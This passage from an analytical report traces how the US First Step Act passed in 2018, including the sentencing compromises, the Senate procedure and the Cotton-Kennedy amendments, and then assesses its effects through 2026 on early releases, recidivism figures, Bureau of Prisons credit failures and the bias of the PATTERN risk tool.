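The Leadership Conference and the ACLU (2018) warned House members that they would include the vote in their scorecards, which rate legislators on civil rights and civil liberties. The warning had little effect. On 22 May the House passed the bill by 360 votes to 59. Even if all 59 opponents had been Democrats, they would have been less than a third of House Democrats.

In *House Approves Flawed FIRST STEP Act; Senate Must Pass Comprehensive Justice Reform*, the Leadership Conference thanked Lewis, Jackson Lee, Jerry Nadler and other Democrats who had led the opposition, and asked the Senate to write a broader bill. The Brennan Center had already said that if the House passed the bill, it wanted Grassley and the Senate Democrats to "stop this half-hearted reform bill in its tracks".

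## How sentencing reform was added and the bill passed, June to December 2018

Grassley and Durbin stopped the House bill by refusing to let the Senate consider a prison bill without sentencing reform. Over the summer, the White House began to give way. *The First Step is Actually the Next Step After Fifteen Years* (McCurdy, 2019) reports that once it was "painfully clear" that the two senators and many civil rights groups would not move, Kushner signalled for the first time that he was open to some of the SRCA's sentencing provisions. Jesselyn McCurdy lobbied Congress for the ACLU, one of those groups.

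Kushner still had to persuade Trump, who as late as March 2018 had said that getting tough on drug dealers included the death penalty.

### Alice Johnson and Willie Horton

Police arrested Alice Marie Johnson, a first-time offender, in a Memphis cocaine trafficking case in 1993, and she received a life sentence without parole. By 2018 she was 63 and had served more than 21 years, and the Obama administration had turned down three requests to shorten her sentence, as Hopwood notes.

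Kim Kardashian West saw a video about Johnson on Twitter and phoned Kushner's wife, Ivanka Trump, who put her in touch with him. Time reports that sceptical White House officials cancelled a first meeting with the president at the last minute and asked for a thousand letters in support of Johnson. Kardashian West showed them that Johnson had that support, lined up a job for Johnson and met the president in the Oval Office on 30 May. He commuted Johnson's sentence a week later, and the public responded warmly.

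White House officials told Time that this meeting was the turning point. It could have mattered for sentencing reform, but it came too late to be the turning point for prison reform, because Trump had promoted that at his own summit on 18 May and the House had passed the bill on 22 May. A prison-only bill would have done almost nothing for someone in Johnson's position, since a life sentence has no release date for credits to bring forward. By freeing her, Trump had accepted that a court could lock up a drug offender for too long.

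But Trump was still worried about a repeat of the Willie Horton case. Horton, a convicted murderer, raped a woman while on a weekend furlough from a Massachusetts prison, and Republican advertisements about the case helped defeat Michael Dukakis, the state's governor, in the 1988 presidential race. In early August 2018 Trump told a group of mostly Republican governors at his golf club in Bedminster, New Jersey, that he might face a similar case. Phil Bryant of Mississippi answered that reform would reduce crime overall, and that Trump should not let the fear of an attack advertisement stop him.

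But CNN reports that Cotton saw Trump at the White House after the Bedminster meeting and revived the fear. On the same day, McConnell told Trump that the bill divided Republicans too much for a vote before the midterm elections in November, and Trump agreed to wait. "At that point, we thought everything had died," Van Jones said. In return for the delay, McConnell promised Kushner a vote after the elections if a count showed enough support.

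On 5 September Kushner brought Jones and Kardashian West to the Oval Office, where they spent about half an hour with Trump. Whenever he mentioned Horton, they mentioned Johnson. Kardashian West said they told him, "Alice is your legacy." Jones said the president had hesitated because "he was afraid."

This was a weak argument about risk, because one grandmother's good conduct is little guide to what thousands of released prisoners will do. But Trump was worried about a story that opponents could tell on television, so another story may have been the right reply. *The Fight for the First Step Act*, a blog version of Hopwood's argument on the Prison Professors website, makes a better argument. If members of both parties vote for a bill in large numbers, neither party can easily blame the other when a released prisoner commits a terrible crime, a protection Dukakis lacked in 1988.

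CNN's account warrants some caution because Jones, one of its main sources, was also a CNN host, and many of the others are unnamed officials who wanted the bill to pass. Neither Cotton nor McConnell gives his own version of the conversations with Trump.

### What each side gave

While Trump hesitated, House and Senate members negotiated over which parts of the SRCA to add. They settled on shorter mandatory minimums for repeat drug offenders, a wider safety valve, an end to the stacking of gun counts, and the retroactive crack provision.

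The progressive groups mostly failed to get the sentencing changes applied to people already in prison. The SRCA of 2015 would have helped more of these prisoners, but in the autumn of 2018 congressional staff told a meeting of reform groups that most of the changes would now apply only to future cases. Hopwood had friends in federal prison whom retroactivity would have helped. He says he argued for it at every meeting he attended, but the votes "just weren't there". McCurdy reports that police groups and some Republicans had opposed making any of the sentencing provisions retroactive.

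Crack was the exception, with about 2,600 prisoners expected to benefit. It was probably the easiest case to defend, because Congress had already decided in 2010 that the old penalties were too harsh. After the 2010 law, the U.S. Sentencing Commission lowered its crack guidelines retroactively, and in 2018 it reported that prisoners released early under that change reoffended at the same rate as those who had served their full terms.

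Police and prosecutors' groups also wanted a longer list of offences that disqualify a prisoner from earned-time credit. The sponsors added certain fentanyl crimes to win over the Fraternal Order of Police and the National District Attorneys Association. Ted Cruz, who had voted against the SRCA in committee, said he would consider supporting the bill if the sponsors added more offences. Durbin told the Senate that they had accepted between six and ten of the crimes on Cruz's list.

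| | House bill, May 2018 | Final Act, December 2018 | Who had pressed for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing provisions | None | Four, from the SRCA | Grassley, Durbin and the civil rights groups |
| Retroactive sentencing changes | None | Crack only | Civil rights groups wanted more; police groups and some Republicans wanted none |
| Offences that bar earned-time credit | 48 | 68 | Police and prosecutors' groups, and Cruz |
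| Money authorized per year | $50 million | $75 million | Critics who said the bill lacked funding |
| Independent review of the risk tool | No | Yes | The Leadership Conference |

Progressives also kept out new mandatory minimums like those in the SRCA. CNN reports that Sessions's Justice Department had tried to insert one into early drafts of the House bill until Kushner intervened. The Act did extend some existing minimums to violent felons, as Grassley told the Senate, so Jones and Jackson of #cut50 were not quite right when they claimed in a CNN opinion article that the law would not add time to anyone's sentence.

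Trump endorsed the revised bill at the White House on 14 November, eight days after the midterms. He said it contained "reasonable sentencing reforms" and would keep dangerous and violent criminals off the streets, and he told the Senate he would be "waiting with a pen". Sessions had left the Justice Department by then. The ACLU, the Brennan Center and the Sentencing Project had all criticized the House bill but now supported the revised one.

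### Which police groups supported it

Endorsements from the police mattered because McConnell had asked for them and because Cotton's case rested on public safety. By the time of the vote, the sponsors had a good many. The list that Durbin put into the Congressional Record's *Save Our Seas Act of 2017* (2018), the official transcript of the Senate debate, includes:

- the Fraternal Order of Police, the largest police organization in the country
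- the International Association of Chiefs of Police
- the International Union of Police Associations
- the National Organization of Black Law Enforcement Executives
- the National District Attorneys Association and the Association of Prosecuting Attorneys
- 172 former federal prosecutors and senior officials, among them two Republican attorneys general, Michael Mukasey and Alberto Gonzales

Two of these supporters, the federal prison workers' union and Law Enforcement Leaders to Reduce Crime and Incarceration, had opposed the House bill in May, partly because it left out sentencing reform. So adding shorter prison sentences gained the bill some law enforcement support, though Republican leaders had expected the opposite.

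Law enforcement support was not complete. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, displayed a chart during the debate to argue that no national law enforcement group backed the bill and that most state and local ones opposed it. Durbin's list shows that he was wrong about the national groups. Still, several of them are missing from both that list and the longer one Grassley published the next day, including the National Sheriffs' Association, the National Association of Police Organizations and the Federal Law Enforcement Officers Association. Grassley could instead cite a letter from sixty individual sheriffs. A group's absence from the lists does not prove that it opposed the bill, but Pat Toomey, a Pennsylvania Republican who was leaning towards the bill, said officers across his state had told him of their concerns.

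### Why more than 80 votes were not enough

On 15 November, the day after Trump endorsed the bill, McConnell told him in the Oval Office that the Senate would not vote on it until the following year, according to two administration officials cited by CNN. A delay could easily have killed the bill. Unfinished bills die when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have had to start again in January, when Democrats would take control of the House.

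However many senators support a bill, they have no practical way to force a vote on it if the majority leader refuses. According to Time, McConnell had given the supporters a checklist: find 60 votes, find time in a crowded schedule, and win the support of law enforcement groups.

The bill needed 60 votes in the Senate. If all 49 members of the Democratic caucus voted yes, it needed only 11 of the 51 Republicans. Mike Lee, who was doing much of the counting, went well past 11, and later thought of Cruz as Republican supporter number "29 or 30". Lee was probably trying to show McConnell that most of the party was in favour, since McConnell had complained in 2016 that the subject divided his members. At the end of November, however, the office of John Cornyn, McConnell's deputy, was telling the White House that the bill did not have enough votes and that support was weaker than it looked. Vice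 President Mike Pence and White House staff made their own count and found more than 60.

Both counts may have been honest. A senator can be willing to vote yes if a bill reaches the floor and still prefer that it never does, because a yes would anger some sheriffs at home and a no would annoy the president. McConnell was protecting these members as well as the open opponents, so growing support did not by itself give him a reason to act. One administration official told CNN that McConnell had to conclude that refusing would be worse than going ahead.

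Supporters therefore pressed McConnell to hold a vote. FreedomWorks organized thousands of calls to his office and ran a campaign in Texas, Cornyn's home state. Advocates held events and wrote newspaper articles in several other states so that senators there would feel safer supporting the bill. Trump called McConnell several times and urged him on Twitter to hold the vote, but Kushner persuaded Trump not to attack McConnell publicly. Lee lobbied his colleagues by phone, by text and over lunch.

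Cruz then agreed to support the bill, which CNN treats as a pivotal moment. The Brennan Center for Justice also mentions compromises that won over Cornyn. To make room in the Senate schedule, Republicans on the Judiciary Committee offered some of the floor time they had set aside for confirming judges, even though judges were among the top priorities of McConnell and his party.

By 10 December the bill's supporters had more than 80 likely votes but still no date for a vote. That day Darrell Scott, a Black pastor and early Trump supporter, warned McConnell's lawyer that he would send "500 angry black people" to the majority leader's office. Kushner and other White House aides appealed to McConnell again, arguing that he should show that critics like Cotton did not run the Republican conference. That evening Kushner promoted the bill on Sean Hannity's Fox News programme, which Trump liked to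 watch.

McConnell announced the next day that the Senate would take up the bill. He gave two reasons, "the request of the president" and improvements that several members had secured. Neither concerned the number of votes. Grassley later thanked him for "staying true to his word". That was generous but defensible, because McConnell had promised a vote after the midterms if the bill had enough support, and he held one after its supporters spent four weeks proving that it did.

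### How the bill became an amendment to a marine debris bill

The Senate had about ten days left before Christmas, and Cotton could have used up most of them even without the votes to defeat the bill. When a senator objects to bringing up a new bill, the majority leader usually has to overcome two filibusters, one on the motion to begin debate and another on the bill itself. Overcoming each one takes a motion that needs 60 votes, a wait of at least a day, and up to 30 hours of further debate.

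McConnell avoided one of these rounds by using S. 756, the Save Our Seas Act, a bill about rubbish in the ocean. The Senate had already passed it, and the House had sent it back with changes. Senate rules let the leader bring up a bill returned this way without first debating whether to consider it. McConnell moved to accept the House's version with one further amendment, number 4108, which contained the entire First Step Act. The official transcript of the debate is therefore titled "Save Our Seas Act of 2017".

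The procedure also limited what other senators could add, including popular amendments that could have upset the bargain. Cory Gardner, a Colorado Republican, wanted to protect people from federal prosecution for marijuana business that their state allows. He believed his amendment had enough support in both parties to pass, but he needed every senator's consent to set aside the pending amendment, and Grassley objected.

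### The Cotton-Kennedy amendments

Cotton and Kennedy did get votes on their amendment, which they divided into three parts. Between them, the parts would have done the following:

1. The Bureau of Prisons would have had to notify every victim before it released a prisoner early, and the victim could have sent a statement that the Bureau had to read.
2. The Bureau would have had to publish regular figures on the people it released early, without names, showing their past crimes and any new arrests.
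3. More prisoners would have lost access to earned-time credit, including anyone serving more than a year for a crime that involved force, or the threat of it, against a person or property.

Supporters called these poison pills, meaning amendments designed to make a bill unacceptable to some who had agreed to vote for it. Both wings of the coalition made this charge. In its *Key Vote Alert on the Cotton-Kennedy Amendment to the First Step Act*, FreedomWorks called the three parts "deceitfully crafted" and warned senators that it would count the votes in its ratings. The ACLU (2018) and the Leadership Conference told the Senate that the amendment's only purpose was to undermine bipartisan support and kill the bill.

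Kennedy rejected the label, calling the notice to victims a matter of fairness and the published figures a matter of transparency. He had a point about the figures, since it is hard to see why a reformer would abandon the bill over them. His defense of the notice was more doubtful. Durbin explained in the Congressional Record that federal law already gave victims the right to be told about a release or to decline notice. About 160,000 people, or one victim in ten, had declined over the previous five years. Some were parents who did not want a child to relive the crime. The amendment would have told them anyway, so Crime Survivors for Safety and Justice, a group with more than 30,000 members, opposed it.

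The new exclusion was the part most likely to break the coalition. Durbin said the Sentencing Commission could not calculate its full effect but thought it would bar at least 30,000 people, roughly one federal prisoner in six. He also claimed never to have seen Cotton's definition before, which is odd because the federal gun law that the bill was amending to end stacking defines a violent crime in almost the same words. Cotton had applied a familiar legal test to a new purpose, so Durbin's objection to the wording was much weaker than his objection to the number.

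The best evidence that Cotton wanted to stop the bill, not just toughen it, concerns Cruz's list. The sponsors discovered that they had mistakenly left the crimes on that list out of the text and asked for unanimous consent to add them. According to Durbin, Cotton and the Republican leadership objected, and Cotton then put some of the same crimes into his own amendment. If Cotton had only wanted to exclude prisoners convicted of those crimes, he could have let the sponsors add them immediately. He may have had another explanation, but Durbin's is the only account of the episode in the debate. Some senators who voted with Cotton were plainly sincere. Toomey, for example, supported all three parts of the amendment while seriously considering voting for the bill.

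Kennedy also objected to the bill as a whole. He argued that justice means people get what they deserve, an idea he traced through C. S. Lewis and Immanuel Kant back to Saint Augustine. In his view, if Congress thinks federal sentences are unjust, it should change them openly rather than leave prison officials to decide who goes home early. The Leadership Conference had made a similar argument in May, when it insisted on sentencing reform. It was a good argument against the House bill, but Kennedy was using it against a bill that did change sentences, while complaining that the Senate had not "focused on the sentencing part".

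The Senate rejected all three parts on 18 December, by 32 to 67, 33 to 66 and 37 to 62, according to the legislative tracker Bill Sponsor. The roll call in the Congressional Record shows that 36 of the 50 Republicans present voted for the last part, including McConnell, Cornyn and Cruz. The other fourteen, including Grassley, joined all but one of the Democrats to defeat it. If those fourteen had voted with their party, it would have passed, and the Democrats would have had to decide whether they still wanted the bill.

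The senators then adopted Cruz's amendment, which lengthened the list of excluded crimes and changed a provision on faith-based programmes. They passed the bill by 87 to 12, with 38 Republicans in favour. Lindsey Graham, a supporter, missed the vote because he was in Afghanistan. Days earlier, some senior senators had been declaring the bill dead until the next Congress, according to Politico's *House Clears Trump-Backed Criminal Justice Reform*.

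### Who caused the outcome

Those involved disagreed about who deserved the most credit. In the Congressional Record's *First Step Act* (2018), Grassley said that Trump had "closed the deal", and mentioned that he himself had first asked Kushner about the subject, early in the administration. Durbin praised Kushner for mobilizing conservatives. Jones and Jackson gave "the bulk of the credit" to former prisoners and their families. Hopwood called Kushner the most important person outside Congress.

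Much of this disagreement disappears if we separate two decisions, since different people could have caused each one. The White House decided during the summer to accept sentencing reform, and McConnell decided in December to allow a vote.

#### Why the White House accepted sentencing reform

McCurdy credits Grassley, Durbin and the civil rights groups together, because Kushner changed his position only after they had all refused a prison-only bill. The Brennan Center implies much the same when it presents the November compromise as a breakthrough that met the goals of the SRCA. McCurdy's organization and the Brennan Center had both refused to back a prison-only bill, so this account reflects well on them.

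Hopwood agrees that holding out worked, but only because Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, "backed that play". Grassley had been moving Trump's judicial nominees through the Senate, so by the summer of 2018 the White House owed him a great deal. In Hopwood's view, the groups' slogan of sentencing reform or nothing probably had little effect, because reform groups lack the money and voters that give the insurance and drug industries influence over politicians. Hopwood has an interest in his account too, since he had supported the prison-only bill while those groups were attacking it.

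Grassley and the groups demanded the same thing over the same months, and neither held out in the Senate while the other gave in, so the order of events there cannot separate their effects. Two earlier defeats help a little. In May the groups held out in the House without a powerful Republican on their side, and they lost 360 to 59. In 2016 Grassley and the groups were on the same side but got nothing, because there was no Republican president who wanted a bill. This suggests that holding out needed both an insider like Grassley and a White House eager for a deal.

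The groups may still have been necessary. Grassley had less formal power than it seemed, because McConnell eventually brought the text to the floor as an amendment to another bill, which required no committee's approval. But a prison-only bill needed Democratic votes. Cotton's side had at least a dozen Republicans, so supporters would have needed about twenty Democrats to reach 60. Durbin, Booker and Harris had promised to withhold their votes, and the opposition of the ACLU and the NAACP made it easier for other Democrats to do the same. It is unclear how much easier, and most House Democrats had ignored those groups in May.

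The most persuasive testimony for the holdouts comes from Jones and Jackson, who had disagreed with them and supported the House bill. In December they were still annoyed with the "liberal establishment", but they wrote that its concerns "yielded a stronger bill in the Senate".

Hopwood says that Grassley's influence led the White House to include sentencing reform, but he also says that some people there had always planned to add it after the House vote. If that plan was firm, Grassley's influence was unnecessary. The White House may have been divided and Grassley may have strengthened one side, but nobody has published a document from the spring of 2018 that would settle the question.

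#### Whether the House vote was necessary

Hopwood argues that the holdouts benefited from the House passing the bill in May despite their objections. Without that vote, he thinks, the White House would have had no momentum, the sentencing compromise would not have happened and the bill would probably have failed.

The vote had no legal effect in the end, because the Act became law through S. 756 and the House had to vote on it again on 20 December. It mattered politically because it showed that nearly every House Republican would support a bill to let people out of prison earlier, and it gave Kushner a success that he would not want to waste. That makes Hopwood's claim plausible, but the sequence fits the other view just as well. The White House wanted prison reform before the House voted, and it might have offered sentencing reform sooner if the House had refused.

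In May, the Leadership Conference had worried that a large House majority for a weak bill would undermine the Senate's case for a fuller one, but this did not happen. Many early supporters had also assumed that Trump would never accept shorter sentences, and he did so within six months.

#### Who moved McConnell

The evidence favours Trump, with Kushner behind him, as the main influence on McConnell's decision to hold a vote. McConnell cited the president's request in his announcement, and he had not held a vote in 2016, when Republicans were just as divided but the president was a Democrat. But Trump's endorsement on 14 November did not move McConnell by itself. Over the next four weeks, the bill was changed to satisfy Cruz, the Judiciary Committee gave up time, and conservative groups applied pressure. These events were too close together to tell which was decisive.

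Conservative groups deserve much of the credit for making it politically safe for conservative members to vote yes. Hopwood calls Right on Crime, the Koch network, FreedomWorks and the American Conservative Union "indispensable" for this reason. The Brennan Center lists the Koch brothers among those who pressed McConnell. FreedomWorks no longer had any connection with the Koch family, so the thousands of calls it generated were not part of the Koch network's effort. CNN corrected its article on this point.

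The influence of former prisoners is harder to test. Hopwood says their stories moved politicians in ways that research papers could not, and that they had never before had a part in shaping a federal bill. Jones and Jackson credit Topeka Sam's speech at the White House summit on 18 May with protections for women in prison that they say Congress added days later, but the bill that the House committee approved on 9 May already limited the shackling of pregnant prisoners. The speech did not produce that limit, though Sam and others may well have lobbied for it before then.

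#### What waiting cost

Refusing the House bill clearly worked for people who cared about sentencing. McCurdy points out that almost everyone who benefited in the first six months benefited through the sentencing provisions, which early supporters had been willing to give up. This was partly because the good-time change had not yet taken effect.

But the delay hurt people in prison. If the Senate had passed the House bill in May, the 4,000 or so prisoners whom its supporters expected to leave early could have gone home about seven months sooner. The prison half of the bill also became less generous while senators bargained over the other half, as the list of excluded offences grew from 48 to 68. Prisoners with the fentanyl convictions added that autumn, for example, could have earned credits under the House bill, which the ACLU opposed, but cannot under the final bill, which it supported.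 Some of the additions helped win the police endorsements and Ted Cruz's vote, without which McConnell might never have allowed sentencing reform onto the floor.

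## What the Act did in federal prisons and courts, 2019 to 2026

Judges began cutting old crack sentences under section 404 soon after Trump signed the Act. The Bureau of Prisons did not start releasing people on earned-time credits until January 2022, according to *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. McCurdy was therefore right in 2019 that nearly all the early beneficiaries owed their release to the sentencing provisions, but the Act's prison provisions had barely begun to take effect. Since 2022 the credits have freed about ten times as many people as section 404 has.

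### Which half of the bargain helped more people

By the end of September 2020, judges had reduced 3,705 crack sentences under section 404, according to The Federal Docket's *U.S. Sentencing Commission Releases Data on Sentence Reductions* (2021). These sentences had averaged 274 months, and judges cut them by an average of about six years. The Sentencing Project's *The First Step Act* (2023) put the later total at about 4,000, although supporters had expected only about 2,600 people to benefit. Of the people who benefited, 92 percent were Black. Few more reductions will follow, because section 404 covers only crimes committed before August 2010.

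Compassionate release grew even faster. Before the Act, an average of 24 people a year got out this way. Once the Act let prisoners ask a judge themselves, judges released 55 in 2019 and 2,611 in 2020, when Covid was spreading through the prisons. That fell to 1,399 in 2021 and 585 in 2022. In fiscal 2025 judges granted 391 of 2,719 requests, according to preliminary Sentencing Commission figures relayed by White Collar Advice, a prison consultant's website. Prisoners filed 95 percent of the requests themselves. The number granted was still sixteen times the average before the Act.

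Earned-time credits reached far more people. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Federal Bureau of Prisons’ Use of First Step Act* (2026) counted 41,548 people who left the Bureau's custody early through these credits in fiscal years 2022 to 2024.

| Provision | People who benefited | Gain per person |
|---|---|---|
| Section 404 (crack) | About 4,000 by 2023 | Six years on average |
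| Compassionate release | About 4,600 from 2019 to 2022 | Nearly five years on average in 2020 |
| Earned-time credit | 41,548 in fiscal 2022 to 2024 | At most one year off the prison term, plus an earlier move to a halfway house or home |

The gain from credits is usually modest. The data scientist Avinash Bhati studied the Act's effect for the Council on Criminal Justice, a think tank. According to Criminal Legal News, he found that people released under the Act in 2023 had served 82.1 percent of their sentences, compared with 89.7 percent for similar people released earlier. The difference is about five months on a five-year sentence, and it also includes the effects of good-time credit and compassionate release.

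Section 404 cut about 24,000 years of imprisonment (4,000 people times six years). If earned-time credits cut five months each for 41,548 people, they cut about 17,000 years in total, and they cannot have cut more than about 42,000. This one sentencing provision therefore cut roughly as much prison time as three years of credits, for about a tenth as many people. But most of section 404's effect is over, while the credits were freeing almost 14,000 people a year.

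The comparison also leaves out most of what the holdouts of 2018 won, because sections 401 to 403 apply to future cases and take years to show results. A repeat drug offender who received the new 15-year minimum in 2019, instead of the old 20-year one, would leave prison around 2032 instead of 2036 with full good-time credit. In 2026 that person would still be in prison under either minimum. The wider safety valve should help sooner, since many of the minimums it sets aside are only five or ten years. But the forecast of 2,100 people a year was for the SRCA's version, and the Supreme Court has since read the Act's version narrowly.

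The results support both the prison bill's defenders, who said that credits would get a lot of people home, and their critics, who said that the big reductions were in sentencing. If reformers had accepted the House bill in May 2018 and never got anything else, they would have missed out on the six-year sentence cuts.

### Why the recidivism rate looks so good

The Bureau counts someone as a recidivist if police arrest them again or they return to federal prison within three years of release. An arrest counts even without a conviction, and a return for breaking the rules of supervision counts too. By the Bureau's figures, 9.7 percent of the 44,673 people released under the Act between 2020 and January 2024 met this definition. The rate for everyone who left federal prison in 2019 was 44.8 percent. Supporters often compare the two rates, as The Sentencing Project did with an earlier pair,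 12 percent and 45 percent, which it called a "stark contrast".

Most of that contrast comes from who is in each group. The risk ratings and the list of excluded offences select people who are unlikely to be arrested again, so a low rate is expected. They have also had less time to be rearrested. The 44.8 percent figure covers three full years after release, but someone who left prison under the Act in December 2023 had been out for only a few weeks when the count ended.

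In *First Step Act: An Early Analysis of Recidivism*, Bhati (2024) tried to correct for both problems. He estimated that 21.5 percent of people who left prison before the Act took effect would have reoffended if they had had the same mix of risk ratings, and the same time in the community, as the people released under it. He did not have individual records, so he worked from published government totals and filled the gaps with assumptions.

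The raw gap between 44.8 and 9.7 percent is about 35 points. Differences in risk and time account for about 23 of them, or two-thirds. The remaining 12 points are still a large difference, because even after adjusting for both, people released under the Act reoffended at less than half the rate of the comparison group.

Bhati himself thinks it unlikely that the prison programmes account for all of those 12 points. Only about 54 percent of the people released under the Act had completed a programme designed to reduce reoffending, and those who had may already have been the most determined to stay out of prison. The four risk levels are also broad, so two people rated low can differ in ways that matter, such as whether they have a family to go home to. The pandemic disrupted police and courts while both groups were out, but not for the same months, so it could have distorted the comparison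 in either direction.

Criminal Legal News reported that the 2023 version of the study put the rates at 12.4 percent for people released under the Act and 19.8 percent for the comparison group. A year later the first rate had fallen and the second had risen. This is odd because the method adjusts for the risk ratings of the people released and how long they had been out, so a change in either should have pushed both rates the same way. Something else must have changed, but the published totals aren't detailed enough to identify it.

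There appears to be no sign that early release has increased crime, and only weak evidence that the Act has reduced it. The Justice Department argues that a proper test has to follow the people released in fiscal 2023 for three years, so the earliest an answer could come is 2026. But the Department's duty to report to Congress on the Act expired in 2025, and GAO has asked Congress to consider renewing it.

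### Credits that prisoners earned but could not use

The Bureau could not at first keep track of the credits each person had earned. It adopted an interim calculation in January 2022 and later replaced it with an automated one that took more factors into account. GAO reported in 2023 that some people may have lost credits they thought they had because of the change. The Bureau issued full written procedures in November 2022, almost four years after the Act passed. At one point it also told staff that a release date became fixed 18 months ahead, so credits earned after that would not make release earlier. It later revised this policy, which The Sentencing Project considered contrary to the plain text of the Act.

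By 2024 the Bureau was reliably applying the first year's worth of credits, which lets prisoners start supervised release early. GAO found that the Bureau had applied these credits in full for 98 percent of the people GAO examined. Credits beyond the first year's worth should move a prisoner to a halfway house or home confinement, but the Bureau did not apply these in full for 21,190 of 29,934 people, or 71 percent. Some moved late, and others were still in prison at the end of the year.

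One cause was that staff mistakenly planned transfers around a projected release date that counted only the credits a prisoner had already earned. They started the paperwork 17 to 19 months before that date. Because prisoners keep earning credits every month, the real transfer date was often much earlier than the one staff were working towards, and it could already have passed by the time they began.

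Peter Navarro, a Trump adviser, noticed the same fault while in prison in 2024 for contempt of Congress. In *From Prison Cell to Federal Reform* (2026), he claims that it kept tens of thousands of first-time, nonviolent offenders locked up for months too long. GAO's count of 21,190 people makes a number of that size believable, but not all of them were first-time offenders, and some stayed in prison for other reasons, such as another authority's unresolved claim to custody.

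Staff at all four prisons that GAO visited mainly blamed a shortage of halfway house beds. Officials at the Bureau's headquarters said there was no serious national backlog, but could not say how often a lack of space had delayed a transfer. The Leadership Conference had warned in 2018 that credits would be worth little if the Bureau had nowhere to send people. The warning was accurate about halfway houses but less so about the credits as a whole, because the year of early supervised release does not need a bed.

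The delays also cost money. BOP Reform's *Earned, Not Applied* (2026), an article on an advocacy website, compares a daily cost of about $130 for a person in prison with $55 for home confinement, although the second figure is five years older. It estimates the total waste at $93 million a year, within a range of $8 million to $313 million. The range is so wide mainly because the Bureau doesn't publish how many days of credit go unused.

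People with medium or high risk ratings fared worst. About 25,000 of them were eligible to earn credits at the end of 2024, and the Act lets them use those credits if a warden approves. In the two years to February 2025, the Bureau received 304 requests and approved 36, all from people rated medium risk. Hopwood had accepted that the bill gave the people most likely to reoffend the weakest incentive to change, but in practice they have had almost no incentive unless they can lower their rating.

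### Plenty of money and too few classes

Congress authorized $75 million a year in the final Act and has appropriated $409 million in every year since fiscal 2021. Opponents of the House bill had called it an unfunded mandate, which turned out to be wrong.

The Bureau has had trouble providing enough classes. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that prisons offered far fewer programmes than the Bureau's public guide implied, because they lacked teachers and classrooms and often kept prisoners locked in their cells. GAO read the files of 16 prisoners and found that ten had waited more than two years for at least one programme. That sample is too small to prove much by itself, but of the roughly 140,000 people in federal prison in March 2024, 23 percent had completed no programmes since the start of 2022.

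The Bureau spent $258.7 million of the money on free phone calls for all prisoners, whether or not they took part in programmes. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded that the Bureau had no clear authority to do so. The Bureau had also paid itself about $106 million more than it calculated the calls had cost. About $120 million more went to the Labor Department for job training grants, but recipients had drawn less than $40 million by December 2025.

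Prisoners earned credits despite the shortage, because the Bureau gives them to anyone who fills in the assessments and doesn't turn down a recommended programme, even while they wait for a place. It would be unfair to keep people in prison longer because the Bureau has too few teachers. But Congress meant the credits as a reward for taking part, and they worked much like a more generous good-time credit for the 24 percent of people who left early on credits in fiscal 2022 to 2024 without having completed any programme.

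It is also unclear how much the programmes help. By September 2025 the Bureau had finished evaluating two of its 48 programmes for reducing reoffending, one of them an anger management course. Among people who returned to prison, those who had completed the course stayed out for about 20 months, compared with 17 for those who had not. The evaluators did not say whether the difference could be due to chance.

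### The risk tool and its errors

A tool called PATTERN determines who can spend credits. It adds up points for 15 factors, with separate scales for men and women. Four factors, such as age at assessment, are beyond a prisoner's control, while the other eleven, such as misconduct in prison and completed programmes, can change over time. The total puts each person in one of the four risk levels.

The Justice Department introduced version 1.3 of PATTERN in May 2022 to correct scoring and coding errors in the early versions. The National Institute of Justice, the Department's research arm, tests the tool every year, and in August 2024 it reported that the new version had neither solved nor worsened the racial bias overall. PATTERN still predicted too much reoffending for Black, Hispanic and Asian people compared with white people, and too little for Native Americans. The error had shrunk for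 Hispanic men but grown for Black men and women.

This means that when a Black and a white prisoner have the same rating, the Black prisoner is less likely to be arrested again. The civil rights groups of 2018 had relied on ProPublica's finding about a different kind of error in a Florida tool. Defenders of that tool could reply that a given score meant roughly the same risk for both races, but PATTERN's defenders can't. A prisoner whom PATTERN wrongly rates medium instead of low earns credits more slowly and will almost certainly not be able to use them.

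Researchers are looking into whether they could train the tool on convictions instead of arrests, since arrests partly reflect where the police patrol. They don't yet know whether they can get the data. The independent checks that Hopwood trusted have found the problem, but nobody has fixed it in the eight years since the Act passed.

### What the Bureau changed from late 2024 to 2026

In October 2024 the Bureau began planning transfers around a date that includes the credits a prisoner can expect to earn. The following summer its new director, William Marshall, set up a task force to correct dates by hand and to find people in halfway houses who could live at home. Each person who goes home frees a halfway house bed for someone still in prison. The Bureau also began adding the credits to the time allowed by the Second Chance Act, which permits up to a year of halfway house or home confinement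 at the end of any sentence.

Navarro thinks Marshall's team deserves praise for this. But according to NOTUS's *Bureau of Prisons Wastes Millions Holding Inmates It Could Transfer to Halfway*, another GAO report in 2026 found that the Bureau was still moving people to halfway houses long after they became eligible, and Senator Cory Booker said progress was too slow. On 24 September 2026 the Bureau of Prisons (2026) announced a First Step Act Office, reporting directly to Marshall, to oversee the credits and the programmes. A central office at least addresses the right problem, because GAO had complained in January that headquarters left prisons and regions to interpret the rules for themselves.

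The courts forced another change. Under the Act, prisoners can start earning credits once their sentence begins, which may be while they are in a local jail waiting for transport. The Bureau's regulation made them wait until they reached their assigned prison. Several courts held that the Bureau had no right to add this condition. The federal appeals court for the First Circuit did so in April 2026, in a ruling about time in state custody (Muyskens, 2026, *Federal Inmates Can Earn Credits In State Lockup, 1st Circ. Says*).

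The Bureau relented that August and issued a new rule, which took effect on 30 September. The Bureau expects the rule to give affected prisoners an average of nearly 24 days of credit and save taxpayers $54 million a year, according to IANS's *US expands prison time credits for foreign sentences*.

### How the bargain's wording reached the Supreme Court

To win votes, the sponsors had made most of the sentencing changes apply only to future cases. Prisoners who were left out had good reason to go to court over exactly which cases were excluded.

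Two of the cases concerned section 404. In *Terry v. United States* (2021) the Court held unanimously that people convicted over the smallest amounts of crack cannot use the section, because the 2010 law had not changed the penalties for their offence. Grassley, Durbin, Lee and Booker had told the justices in a brief that they meant to include such people, but the Court followed the text of the Act. In *Concepcion v. United States* (2022) the Court held that a judge who reconsiders a crack sentence may take into account other changes in the law and the prisoner's behaviour since sentencing. Section 404 does not say what a judge may consider, which helped the prisoner's case.

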